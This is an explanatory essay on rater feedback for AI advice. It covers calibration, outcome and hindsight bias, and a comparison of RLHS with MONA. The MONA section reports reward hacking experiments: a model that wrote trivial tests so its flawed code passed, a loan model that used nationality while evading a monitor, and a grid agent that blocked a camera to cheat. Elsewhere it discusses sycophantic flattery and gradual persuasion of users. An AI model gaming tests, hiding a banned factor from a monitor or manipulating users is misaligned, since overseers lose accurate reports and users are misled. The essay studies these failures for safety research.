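Education offers a close parallel to raters who share a mistake. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning in response to being actively engaged in the classroom* (Deslauriers et al., 2019) randomly assigned university physics students to a conventional lecture or to a class in which they worked on problems themselves. Both groups used the same materials. Students who worked on problems learned more, according to a test, but felt they had learned less.

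A smooth lecture makes a subject seem clear, while struggling with a problem makes students notice what they don't understand. An assistant faces the same choice when a user asks for help with homework, because it can explain the answer clearly or make the user attempt it. Immediate ratings may be higher for the explanation. Asking "How much did you learn?" wouldn't solve this, because the physics students were asked roughly that question and misjudged the answer. The parallel is imperfect because the test measured what the students had already learned, so they were misjudging their present knowledge more than the future.

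### How to score a forecast

To find out whether raters' forecasts are accurate, a developer has to compare them with what happened. A single outcome can't show whether a forecast of 80% was right, so the comparison needs many forecasts. A rater is *calibrated* if the events they call 80% likely happen 80% of the time, and likewise for every other probability they give.

The most common score for probability forecasts is the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

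$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the forecast for event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a rater gives a probability of 0.8 to events that happen half the time. The squared gap is 0.2², or 0.04, when the event happens and 0.8², or 0.64, when it doesn't. The average is 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 the rater would get by saying 0.5 every time.

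The students with schoolwork did even worse. If each had stated the average certainty of 74%, and 37% of them had finished on time, their Brier score would have been about 0.37. A forecast of 50% for every student would have scored 0.25, which is better because lower Brier scores mean more accurate forecasts.

A forecast can be calibrated without being useful. Suppose 50 of 100 users will benefit from some advice, and three raters predict which ones.

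| Forecasts | What happens | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for everyone | 50 of 100 benefit | 0.25 |
| 0.8 for one half, 0.2 for the other | 40 of the first 50 benefit, 10 of the others | 0.16 |
| 0.9 for one half, 0.1 for the other | 40 of the first 50 benefit, 10 of the others | 0.17 |

The rater who says 0.5 for everyone is perfectly calibrated but can't tell the users apart. The rater who uses 0.9 and 0.1 is overconfident but distinguishes between them just as well as the one who uses 0.8 and 0.2. Once the developer has enough outcomes to know the right numbers, software can fix that overconfidence by replacing 0.9 with 0.8 and 0.1 with 0.2, but it can't fix forecasts that contain no information about who will benefit.

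The Brier score also rewards honesty. If a rater believes an event has probability $q$ and reports $p$, their expected score is $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$, which is lowest when $p$ equals $q$. A developer could therefore pay raters by their Brier scores without encouraging them to exaggerate, as long as the outcomes eventually become known.

When a rater forecasts the consequences of two responses, we can observe only one of the outcomes for each user. If a user follows the market stall advice, we can't observe what would have happened if she had resigned. The developer can randomly choose which response to show each user and score only the forecasts for that response. Over many users, this gives a fair test of the rater's accuracy.

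### Giving raters a base rate

A *base rate* is how often something happens in similar cases, such as the share of new cafés that survive for three years. People often neglect base rates even when they know them. Buehler and colleagues asked some students to recall how close to the deadline they usually finished assignments, and to keep this in mind while predicting when they would complete the computer task. Doing so made no significant difference. Other students did the same, but also had to work out when they would finish if they followed their usual pattern, and describe how that might happen.

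| Before predicting | Predicted | Actual | Average miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 5.5 days | 6.8 days | 1.8 days |
| Recalled past work | 5.3 days | 6.3 days | 2.0 days |
| Recalled it and applied it to this task | 7.0 days | 7.0 days | 1.9 days |

When students applied their past experience to the present, their forecasts were no longer too optimistic on average, but individual forecasts were as far off as before. Some students had become too pessimistic, and their errors offset those of students who were still too optimistic. Removing the bias helps a developer who averages many ratings, but it does little for someone who needs to predict what a particular user will do.

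Grewenig and colleagues found something similar when they told one group of lay forecasters that 78% of people in a comparable 2019 survey had favoured higher spending. The correct figure was 77%, but the group's average forecast was only 53%, compared with 47% for people who weren't told the 2019 result. The information moved the average forecast about a fifth of the way towards 78%. Offering an extra euro for a correct answer also improved accuracy, but neither measure made the public nearly as accurate as the professors.

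Since people use base rates so little, the software could apply them instead. Averaging the 78% clue and the unaided forecast of 47% would have given 62.5%, far closer to the truth than the forecasters got by themselves. But the clue worked because it came from a nearly identical question. The students in the planning study would have been much too pessimistic had they relied on their own records, because they finished this assignment earlier than they said they usually did. A survival rate for all cafés could also mislead if most of them belong to experienced owners.

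The answer format can also affect forecasts. DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt found in *Forecasting the Results of Experiments* that most changes in format made little difference, but that people gave higher forecasts on sliders covering a wider range. A developer should use the same range for both responses and shouldn't rely much on the exact number.

### Training raters and choosing good ones

Training in probability, working in teams, and grouping the best performers together each made people's forecasts of world events more accurate in a two-year tournament (Mellers and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*). The training taught people to look for comparable past cases and to average several estimates. It improved calibration and helped forecasters tell likely events from unlikely ones.

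Raters could take similar training, but the tournament's questions had clear answers that arrived soon enough to score, which is usually not true of advice. A contractor who rates career advice today may never learn what happened, and practice without feedback gives them little chance to discover a mistake. To provide feedback, a developer could show raters conversations from a completed trial, ask them to predict the participants' later answers, and then reveal the results.

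Testing raters on old cases can also identify the best ones. DellaVigna and Pope used people's effort, confidence and accuracy on some forecasts to predict how well they would do on others. The top 20% of undergraduates and doctoral students selected this way beat the academic experts by 15%. The experts had wrongly expected highly cited colleagues to be more accurate, so a short test may predict a rater's accuracy better than a CV does.

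Such a test needs many cases. If a well-calibrated rater gives each of 25 events an 80% chance, the share that happen could easily fall anywhere between 64% and 96% by luck. A developer who promotes raters on the basis of a dozen predictions will mostly select for luck. The test should also resemble the job, since someone who forecasts purchases well may be poor at predicting how people recover from a break-up.

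### Estimating later outcomes from early measures

A developer can also forecast consequences from past data instead of asking raters to predict them. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang, 2019) proposed a way to estimate the long-term effect of a programme from several short-term measures, called *surrogates*. In its example of a job-training experiment in California, employment records from the first year and a half would have been enough to estimate the effect on employment over nine years.

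For AI advice, the method would work like this:

1. Collect data on past users for whom the developer has both early measures, $S$, and a later outcome, $Y$. The early measures might include a rating, whether the user intends to act, and what they did in the first week.
2. Estimate the average later outcome for each combination of early measures, $h(s) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S = s]$.
3. Randomly assign new users to one of two assistants and record only the early measures.
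4. Calculate $h$ for each new user and compare the averages for the two assistants.

The comparison is valid only under strong assumptions. The two groups of users must be alike at the start, which random assignment should ensure. The early measures must capture every route by which the choice of assistant affects the later outcome. And the link between early measures and outcomes must be the same for the new users as it was for the old ones.

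Flattery can break these last two assumptions. Suppose that 60% of past users who gave five stars were glad of their decision a year later, compared with 40% of those who gave fewer. A new, warmer assistant raises the share of five-star ratings from 50% to 80%. The index then predicts that the share of glad users will rise from 50% to 56%. If the warmth raised ratings without changing the decisions, the true figure is still 50%. The three-week sycophancy trial found a worse pattern, in which the AI with higher helpfulness ratings left its users slightly less satisfied with their social lives.

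Adding measures that are harder to inflate by flattery would help. A developer could ask whether the user checked the advice elsewhere, what she did in the following week, and whether she has run into a problem that the assistant didn't mention. For the café, a signed lease and the first month's takings would be better evidence than star ratings, but they would take longer to collect, and the developer would still need to know how a group of earlier café owners fared.

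## Does knowing the outcome distort the rating?

The main objection to hindsight ratings is that how advice turns out depends partly on luck. A user advised to try a market stall before resigning may lose money because it rains every weekend, while one advised to resign immediately may find the perfect café. Raters who judge by results would then rate the reckless advice above the sensible advice.

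Knowing the outcome can distort a rating in two ways. *Outcome bias* means judging a decision by how it turned out rather than by what the decision-maker could have known at the time. It may lead a rater to blame the advice even while accepting that a wet summer was unlikely. *Hindsight bias* means overestimating, after learning an outcome, how foreseeable it was. A rater with this bias thinks the assistant should have expected the rain.

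### Judging a gamble by whether it paid off

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, told people the odds behind each decision, so the outcome added no relevant information. In their first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a heart operation to relieve a man's pain and lengthen his life, though the operation killed 8% of patients. The students gave this decision an average of 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched cases, a good outcome raised the rating by 0.70.

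In another experiment, students used a scale from −30 to 30 to rate the decision of a man who could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. They gave the decision to gamble 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. The outcome he had missed also affected their ratings. When he took the $200, they gave his decision 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. Oracle hindsight, in which the evaluator also learns about the products a shopper didn't buy, can expose a bad recommendation, but it could also lead evaluators to underrate a sensible one in the same way.

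In the last experiment, the bias made people trust the worse decision-maker. Students imagined someone drawing cards for both of them, where each red card won them $20 apiece. The person drew first from a deck with an unknown mix of colours, then switched to an ordinary deck. Switching made sense after a black card, which suggested that the unknown deck had few reds, but not after a red one. When the person drew a red card, switched and drew another red, 13 students became more willing to let them choose again and one became less willing. When the person drew a black card, switched and drew another black, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

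*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart operation case with 692 adults, each of whom saw only one outcome. They rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a large effect (*d* = 1.10). When the patient made the decision, the average ratings were 1.76 after a success and 0.90 after a failure.

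Only 44 people said that the outcome shouldn't count, and even they rated successes higher than failures, at 1.71 against 0.96. But seven of the eight students Baron and Hershey asked had said that it shouldn't count. Aiyer and colleagues asked this question after people had given their ratings, so some may have been justifying those ratings. Still, a developer can't assume that raters are even trying to ignore luck.

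### Do experts avoid the mistake?

Doctors often review cases after learning what happened to the patient. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, gave 112 anaesthesiologists 21 cases in which a patient had come to harm. They wrote a second version of each case that kept the care the same but changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, or the reverse. The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when the injury became permanent and rose by 28 when it became temporary. The difference was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 pairs.

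Comparing ratings given after good and bad outcomes can't show whether bad outcomes lower ratings or good ones raise them. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome* (Plaum, Visser and colleagues, 2024) therefore gave some of its 191 Dutch doctors no information about the outcome. The table shows how many doctors considered the care adequate.

| Case and standard of care | Bad outcome | No outcome shown | Good outcome |
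|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain, good | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| Trauma, below average | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| Chest pain, poor | 5% | 8% | 24% |

A bad outcome lowered ratings most when the care was good, and a good outcome raised them most when the care was poor. This is partly because ratings of good care had little room to rise and ratings of poor care had little room to fall. In a fourth case, a patient with a headache received excellent care, and the outcome had no detectable effect on ratings. Outcome bias may also have no effect on ratings of clearly excellent advice, but the quality of much of the advice that raters need to compare is less obvious.

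### Why the outcome seems obvious afterwards

The classic evidence for hindsight bias comes from a 1975 paper by Fischhoff, which a medical journal reprinted in 2003 as *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. Students read a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimated the chances of four possible endings. In one group, students who weren't told the ending gave a British victory an average chance of 34%, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. Students who were told a false ending also rated that ending as more likely. In all 24 comparisons, which used four different stories, people gave the ending they believed to be true a higher chance than people who weren't told an ending, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

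Fischhoff then asked other students to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the ending. The average difference was still 9.2 points. In a related study he describes, people forecast what would happen on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened.

Replications have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page that records attempts to repeat the study, lists a successful one by Chen and colleagues in 2021 with 890 people (*d* = 0.60). But *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and only a small effect (*d* = 0.12) across all its comparisons combined. FORRT also lists a failed replication from 2024, but its summary is so similar to that of the Seda paper that both may describe the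 same data.

The Dutch doctors did show hindsight bias. In the abdominal pain case, those who didn't know the outcome put the chance of a bad outcome at 14.9%, while those who knew the case had ended badly put it at 32.4%.

Raters who know the outcome may penalise an AI assistant for failing to warn about things nobody could have expected. An assistant trained on such ratings could learn to put too many warnings in every answer. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) raise a similar concern about hindsight in courts, which judge a defendant's precautions after the harm has happened.

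### Advice that works four times out of five

Suppose a reply gives advice that works for 80% of the users who follow it. Success is worth +1 to the user and failure −1, so the reply is worth 0.8 − 0.2, or +0.6, on average. A more cautious reply always gains the user +0.3. The first reply is better, but a rater who scores it by a single user's outcome will rate it poorly one time in five.

This is unfair to the response that happened to fail, but it needn't mislead training. If raters score 100 independent outcomes this way, the average will usually fall between 0.44 and 0.76, which puts the better reply ahead. The method depends on raters responding to results. A rater who knew the odds and had no outcome bias would give the same score after a success as after a failure, so there would be no point in showing them the outcome.

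Averaging only removes the effects of luck. The next table shows two errors that remain however many ratings the developer collects.

| Situation | Score for success | Score for failure | Successes shown | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate scores and outcomes | +1 | −1 | 80% | +0.6 |
| Raters punish failure too heavily | +1 | −5 | 80% | −0.2 |
| Simulator shows too many failures | +1 | −1 | 60% | +0.2 |

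In the last two rows, the cautious reply wins with a score of +0.3. More ratings would only make the developer more confident of the wrong answer. Even with the correct mix of outcomes, the cautious reply beats the better one if raters score a failure below −2.5. A score that low isn't always a mistake, because a failure might really be that bad for the user. The −5 is wrong here only because we have assumed that the true score for a failure is −1.

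The doctors' ratings offer a rough test of whether real raters punish failure too heavily. In the abdominal pain case, a bad outcome lowered approval by 40 points and a good one raised it by only 4. This looks lopsided, but good outcomes should also be much more common. We can weight the ratings by how likely a bad outcome seemed to the doctors who hadn't seen one:

| Case | Estimated chance of a bad outcome | Weighted average approval | Approval with no outcome shown |
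|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain | 14.9% | 81% | 84% |
| Trauma | 32.1% | 32% | 31% |
| Chest pain | 49.2% | 15% | 8% |

In two of the three cases, averaging almost completely removes the distortion. In the chest pain case, it leaves poor care looking somewhat better than it did when no outcome was given. Plaum and colleagues didn't do this calculation, which assumes that the doctors' estimates were right. It also tests only whether averaging restores the original judgement, while a developer who uses hindsight ratings hopes to improve on it.

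### What an outcome can reveal about the advice

The experiments on outcome bias gave people all the relevant facts, but real raters rarely have them. Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome can be useful evidence when the judge knows less than the decision-maker, especially if the decision-maker has a reason to deceive. A shop chatbot with a private product table is one such decision-maker.

For example, suppose half of all shop chatbots are honest, and 90% of their customers buy a suitable television. The other half flatter their customers, and only 30% of those customers buy a suitable one. If a shopper ends up with an unsuitable television, the chance that the chatbot was a flatterer rises from 50% to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.1), or 87.5%. It is then reasonable for the shopper to lower the chatbot's rating, as it usually was in the RLHS human study.

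Raters can also learn from outcomes what to expect next time. Fischhoff and Beyth describe an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue balls. After two draws of each colour, the chance that the next ball is blue is 50%. If it is blue, the estimate for later draws should rise, to 57% if every mix was equally likely at the start. Fischhoff and Beyth believed that most real cases of hindsight were less sensible than this, and that people were mainly making events seem less surprising. But learning and bias can occur together. Groß and colleagues (2023) found that people who learned the true values of some objects misremembered their earlier estimates but also made better estimates for new objects. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* set out to replicate their work.

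### Rare harms and the limits of averaging

Averaging outcomes works poorly when a small chance of disaster determines whether advice is good. Suppose an assistant tells people with a certain kind of headache to wait a few days. For 999 in 1,000, this saves a pointless trip to hospital, which we score as +1. The remaining person dies, which we score as −5,000. The average score is then about −4, but a random sample of 100 outcomes has a 90% chance of including no deaths. The developer would need about 3,000 outcomes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A doctor could recognise the danger from the reply alone.

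Comparing responses instead of scoring them can hide even a more common harm. Suppose reply A has an outcome worth +1 nine times in ten and −20 otherwise, while reply B changes nothing. A's expected value is 0.9 − 2, or −1.1, so B is better. But a rater who sees one outcome of each will prefer A nine times in ten, and a reward model that fits those choices scores A ln 9, or about 2.2, higher than B. More comparisons of this kind won't help, because they record how often A had the better outcome but not how much worse A was when it failed.

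The reply that only the average matters therefore holds only if raters score outcomes in proportion to their value and the developer collects a large enough and representative set of outcomes. The RLHS experiments didn't test this problem because they trained on choices between two stores, where the worst result was an unsuitable purchase. Advice about health or self-harm could easily raise it.

### Recording the forecast first

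One remedy is to have raters write down what they expect before they learn what happened. The economist Robin Hanson called this "the obvious solution" to hindsight bias in a comment on Yudkowsky's *Hindsight bias* (2007). Raters then can't misremember what they predicted, as people did with Nixon's trips, and the developer can check their calibration. A rater who gave a wet summer a 5% chance also has less reason to blame the assistant if the summer turns out wet.

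This helps with hindsight bias, but probably much less with outcome bias. Baron and Hershey's participants had the 80% figure in front of them and still changed their ratings by 14 points depending on whether the man won.

Raters may also ignore their own forecasts. In *Appropriateness of Care*, a RAND study, eight physicians rated how appropriate an artery operation was for 45 kinds of case and also estimated the chances of outcomes such as a stroke. The researchers used these estimates to calculate how appropriate the operation should be in each case. The calculated ratings correlated significantly and positively with the direct ratings for only two of the eight physicians. This is another reason to leave the final calculation to software, as in the step-by-step forecast.

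### Showing several outcomes

A simulator can generate ten futures for the same advice as easily as one. If eight go well and two go badly, the rater can see that failure is possible but not typical. The rater can also weigh one set of outcomes against another, which should make comparisons more sensitive to how bad the failures are.

Some indirect evidence supports this. Baron and Hershey's students rated the heart operation under both outcomes, and many said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. In the replication, each person saw only one outcome, and the gap between ratings for success and failure was larger. On the same scale, it was 1.36 instead of 0.90 for the physician's decision and 0.86 instead of 0.25 for the patient's. The two groups of people were very different, so the design may not explain the whole change. Neither study showed anyone a realistic mix of outcomes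 side by side.

Ten outcomes are also too few to reliably include rare harms. Even when advice fails 20% of the time, about one in ten sets of ten outcomes will contain no failures. A developer could deliberately include a severe outcome, ask raters how bad it would be, and have software multiply their score by the outcome's estimated frequency. In the headache example, every rater would then see the death, but the result would still depend on knowing that it happens once in 1,000 cases rather than once in 100,000.

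### Rating the advice separately from the result

The developer could also ask raters two questions, one about how well things went and one about how good the advice was given what the assistant could have known. This makes the distinction clear, but people often fail to maintain it. Baron and Hershey told their students to judge the quality of the thinking, and the outcome still affected their ratings.

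Van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, found the same problem among people who train doctors. They asked 62 supervisors to mark trainees' diagnostic reasoning out of ten, where 6 is a pass. Each case had two versions with different outcomes but identical reasoning, including a failure to consider another diagnosis. The average mark was 6.26 when the patient recovered and 5.25 when the patient came to harm. The supervisors then wrote feedback, 97% of which was about the reasoning process rather than the result, and marked the trainees again, but their marks didn't change significantly. Writing about the process evidently isn't enough to remove the influence of the outcome.

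Reminding people of the decision-maker's intentions before they judge may work better. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Sezer and colleagues in which this reduced outcome bias. With an AI assistant, the closest equivalent might be to show raters what information it had when it replied, but this may not have the same effect.

It is more dependable to give the two questions to different people. AHRQ PSNet, a patient-safety site run by a US government agency, recommends hiding the outcome from reviewers who classify diagnostic mistakes and having an independent panel assess the care by a fixed procedure. A rater who never sees the outcome can't be biased by it, but can still be fooled by a persuasive reply, as in any immediate rating. The developer can reduce that risk by giving this rater independent facts, such as the product table. A second rater then scores what happened to the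 user. If the advice scores well but the result scores badly, the developer can check more outcomes of the same advice to see whether the user was unlucky or the first rater missed something.

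## Should a model be rewarded for foreseen or observed consequences?

Raters who know how advice turned out tend to judge it unfairly, and a persuasive response can mislead raters who don't. A developer still has to choose which judgement to train on, and two proposals from 2025 make opposite choices. In RLHS, by Liang and colleagues, raters judge outcomes instead of forecasting them, because the response can distort a forecast. *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), a Google DeepMind paper by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), proposes training on the rater's forecast and not on what happens afterwards.

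Farquhar and colleagues want to prevent *reward hacking*, which means earning a high reward in a way the designer would reject if they understood it. They worry most about AI agents that work through many steps, because these agents can use early steps to make later rewards easier to get. Suppose the café user lets an agent run her accounts for a year, and the developer rewards it for the profit it reports in December. In March, the agent might make choices that each seem harmless to her but serve only to make the December figure look good, and the reward would reinforce those choices.

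### How MONA gives credit

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for its own reward and for the rewards that follow it:

$$r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots$$

MONA cuts off everything after the first term and puts a forecast in its place:

$$r^I_i + r^A_i$$

Here $r^I$ is the instantaneous reward, which is often zero until the task is finished. The other term, $r^A$, is the *non-myopic approval*, an overseer's estimate of how much the action has improved the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer is whoever or whatever supplies the reward. Training goes as follows:

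1. The agent takes one action, such as writing a message or a piece of code.
2. The overseer estimates how useful the action will be later, without seeing what it leads to.
3. Training makes the action more or less likely according to $r^I + r^A$ alone.
4. The agent takes its next action, and the reward for that action has no effect on how training treats the first.

The agent can still learn long plans, but only plans in which each step looks useful to the overseer.

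One of the paper's experiments shows the difference. A model writes tests for a programming problem, then writes code that has to pass those tests. A rater scores the tests, and this score counts a tenth as much as the code's score. The other figures in this table are invented.

| Tests | Weighted score for the tests | Score for the code | Credit for the tests in ordinary training | Credit for the tests in MONA |
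|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Too easy | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.08 |

Ordinary training favours the easy tests because they make the second step easier, while MONA favours the thorough ones because the rater scored them slightly higher. If the rater had scored both sets equally, MONA would give the model no reason to prefer either.

Filan (2025) pressed David Lindner, who worked on MONA, on this point in a podcast interview. Lindner replied that the rater in the experiment, a language model told to check only whether the tests were correct, probably also favored comprehensive tests somewhat. The team hadn't tried rewarding correctness alone. MONA therefore relies on the rater to reward good tests, since the method itself only removes a reason to write bad ones.

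RLHF on single responses, as in InstructGPT, works much like MONA because no later reward depends on the response. The choice between MONA and ordinary training becomes important when developers train models on long conversations or tasks.

### Approval, process and outcome

The idea of training on approval is older than MONA. In 2014, Paul Christiano proposed *approval-directed agents*, which would choose the action their overseer would rate highest instead of pursuing a goal of their own. Farquhar and colleagues describe his aim as similar to theirs and present MONA as a way to formalise and test it.

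MONA is also part of a debate about whether to supervise an AI's process or its outcome. With outcome supervision, a developer rewards the final result, such as a correct answer to a maths problem. With process supervision, which Uesato and colleagues studied in 2022 and Lightman and colleagues in 2023, the developer also scores the steps that led to the result. This seems to prevent reward hacking, since someone checks each step.

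Farquhar and colleagues argue that checking the steps isn't enough if later rewards still count towards earlier actions. Training then favours a process that both looks good and leads to a high final score, which could include a harmful strategy whose steps all pass inspection. The developer therefore has to decide both what the overseer looks at and how far back each reward counts. In their main experiments, Farquhar and colleagues changed only how far back each reward counts.

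### What the experiments found

In the programming experiment, the researchers trained a Gemini 1.5 Flash model on 649 problems, ten times with each method. They told it to act as a "bad programmer", because it was otherwise too good at the task to improve. After about 500 training steps, the model with ordinary training was writing trivial tests and incorrect code that passed them. The MONA model scored lower on the tests it had written but higher on tests that the researchers had held back.

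In the second experiment, the same kind of model summarised loan applications and then accepted or rejected each one from its summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers invented the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. The model earned +1 for making the rewarded decision and −1 for making the other one, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4 (0.7 − 0.3).

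With ordinary training, the model scored above 0.4 and almost never triggered the monitor. When the researchers changed only the applicant's nationality, the model's reward fell sharply, which showed that nationality influenced its decisions in a way the monitor missed. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference.

This experiment provides little evidence about the value of the overseer's foresight. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's score, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the results hardly changed. The benefit seems to have come from not letting the reward for the decision shape the summary.

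In the third experiment, a simple agent on a four-by-four grid was supposed to push one box into a hole, but it could earn a second reward by first blocking the camera that watched the hole. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives final figures from data that Google DeepMind released. After ordinary training, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. After MONA training, it never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

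But the overseer in this comparison had perfect foresight, because the researchers had calculated its approval from an agent that already did the task properly. In another version of the experiment, they added random errors to the approval and varied how many steps the agent optimised over, from one to the whole task. With large errors, the agent needed to optimise over more steps to do the task at all. This also made cheating more likely, although in some settings the agent still did well without cheating.

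These experiments show what happens when training stops passing rewards back to earlier steps. But language models or calculations supplied all the approval, and no human made a forecast, so the results don't tell us whether human raters can foresee consequences well enough to guide an agent.

These experiments also provide little evidence about how much useful performance MONA would sacrifice. The loan model gave up as much as 0.6 of reward per decision, but it could have earned that only by using nationality. The programming model's lower score came from tests it had written itself. In both tasks, the designers didn't want the model to earn the reward it lost. Measuring the loss of useful performance would require a task where the best strategy is one the overseer can't understand.

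### When approval depends on outcomes

A variation on the loan experiment is the most relevant to the comparison with RLHS. The researchers gave each summary to a separate model that they didn't train, let that model decide on the loan, and used the resulting reward as approval for the summary instead of rating it themselves. The model being trained could no longer coordinate with its own later decision, but it learned to write summaries that led the other model to decide by nationality, and the reward hacking returned.

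Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, and not on its results. They list six ways to construct approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

1. The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves, and approves actions that would help.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on.
3. The overseer relies on a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market.
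4. The overseer finishes the task in a simulator and uses the result.
5. The AI finishes the task in a simulator, and the overseer judges the result.
6. The task runs to its end in the real world, which amounts to ordinary training.

A contractor who forecasts the consequences of advice about a café is using the second method. RLHS is closest to the fourth, because a simulated user acts on the response and a simulator generates the result. Farquhar and colleagues warn that with the fourth method, an agent can learn to nudge whoever finishes the task, which in RLHS is the user.

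They cite the loan result as a concrete failure of hindsight feedback, but it is an imperfect test of RLHS. The reward for each loan was deliberately faulty, favouring decisions based on nationality, and it was assigned automatically, without anyone judging whether the outcome was acceptable. An RLHS evaluator makes that judgement and might have objected to how the loans were decided. The experiment shows that faults in an outcome score carry over into approval based on it, which is a danger for RLHS when the evaluator can't see the fault.

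### Can a system outgrow its overseer?

One objection to MONA is that an overseer with poor foresight will limit what the agent learns, because the agent gets no reward for an action unless the overseer can see why it is good. Farquhar and colleagues accept this and give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first took it for a blunder and later considered it brilliant. MONA would make such a move difficult, if not impossible, for an agent to learn.

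They reply that people can recognise a good plan that they couldn't have made themselves. Lindner told Filan that he often reads research proposals he thinks are excellent but would never have come up with. An agent that makes thousands of proposals and learns from such judgements could become better at research than its overseer.

The paper also proves a limited version of this claim. Suppose the approval for an action equals the result the overseer would get by taking over right after it. The agent can always copy the overseer's next action, so if it picks the action with the highest total, it will do at least as well as the overseer, and better wherever it finds an improvement. The proof assumes that the approval is exactly right and training works perfectly.

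Filan, who follows computer Go, doubted that Move 37 was a good example, because commentators seemed to understand it once they had seen it. He thought some opening moves that programs have discovered were better examples, since people may need to look about ten moves ahead to see their point. He suggested training a Go program on the judgement of a strong amateur to see how far it could surpass the amateur. This experiment would measure how much performance is lost by using MONA far more directly than the existing experiments do.

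The reply is less convincing for personal advice. A researcher can often recognise a clever proposal by reading it, but a rater can't tell from a business plan that a café will survive. People often forecast such things poorly, and an agent trained on their forecasts would learn their mistakes no matter how few steps it optimised over.

Better foresight can also make things worse, according to an objection Filan takes from a 2020 post by Richard Ngo. Suppose an AI is writing a book. Its overseer reads the first paragraph, predicts that the finished book will sell well and approves, without realising that the book will be propaganda. The overseer has foreseen a result that looks good but has missed how the AI will achieve it. Filan concluded that an overseer is safe if they don't foresee the good result at all, or if they also see what is wrong with it, but not if they foresee only the good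 result.

Lindner agreed that training could in principle reward such a strategy. He thought it unlikely to arise, because the first steps would have to earn approval before the strategy had paid off. He was more worried about prediction markets, where some traders might foresee a high score without caring how the agent would get it. A developer who gives raters a list of likely consequences should therefore explain in it how each would come about.

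### Where the two proposals differ

| Question | RLHS | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Who forecasts? | A world model that doesn't see the response | An overseer who sees the action but not its results |
| What can the AI gain by influencing? | The user's decision, and how the rater reads the conversation | The overseer's expectations about the current step |
| What if the forecast is wrong? | The AI learns to steer users towards options that the simulation overrates | The AI learns to take actions that the overseer overrates |
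| What if the AI knows more than the overseer? | It can earn reward for a strategy nobody understands, good or bad, if the simulated result looks good | It earns nothing extra for a strategy unless the overseer sees its value |

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the two teams set out to prevent different failures. Liang and colleagues address persuasion within a response, as when a chatbot talks up a television. Farquhar and colleagues address strategy across many steps. They say that MONA can't solve sycophancy, because an assistant can flatter someone in a single step. They also prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but still has an incentive to make the overseer expect good results from its current action. MONA would therefore train the chatbot to flatter the shopper if the shopper were the overseer.

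RLHS has the opposite gap. Its simulated shoppers each made one purchase, so the chatbots had little opportunity to develop a long strategy. An assistant that advised the café user every week for a year would have far more opportunity. It might gradually persuade her to care less about money, until she was delighted with a business that was losing money. She would then rate the assistant highly in hindsight, but a rater shown that year in advance might say that the user would never have agreed to it.

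The teams disagree about how to deal with persuasion. Farquhar and colleagues argue against using RLHS for future superhuman models. They think it will be safer to keep foresight feedback and tackle single-step failures in other ways, such as scalable oversight, which helps people judge work they couldn't assess unaided. This is a prediction about systems much more capable than the ones either team tested. For the systems of 2025, they considered MONA probably unnecessary and recommended better monitoring, so a company with a dishonest shop chatbot could have used RLHS without going against their advice.

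### Could a developer use both?

The simplest way to combine RLHS and MONA would be to show the rater a simulated outcome for each response, as in RLHS, and let each rating affect only that response, as in MONA. Training would then not reward the assistant for preparing for later ratings. But the loan variation worked similarly, and reward hacking returned because the model could still influence whoever acted next. The combination would probably limit strategies that span several responses but leave the incentive to steer the user.

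A more promising version would use the simulation as evidence and have someone outside it judge the advice. This rater would see the world model's account of what might happen to the café user, including how she came to make each choice, but wouldn't have been through those events. In RLHS, by contrast, the simulated user who received the advice also rates it. Lindner similarly told Filan that if a simulator showed you that you would take a drug and later approve of it, you would probably be more suspicious than if someone asked you after you had taken it.

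This rater would see that the television lacks 8K, because the simulation would show it, and might also notice that the user's values had changed. But the rater would have to understand the simulated events. A rater who couldn't, and only checked whether the user looked happy at the end, would be giving hindsight feedback again.

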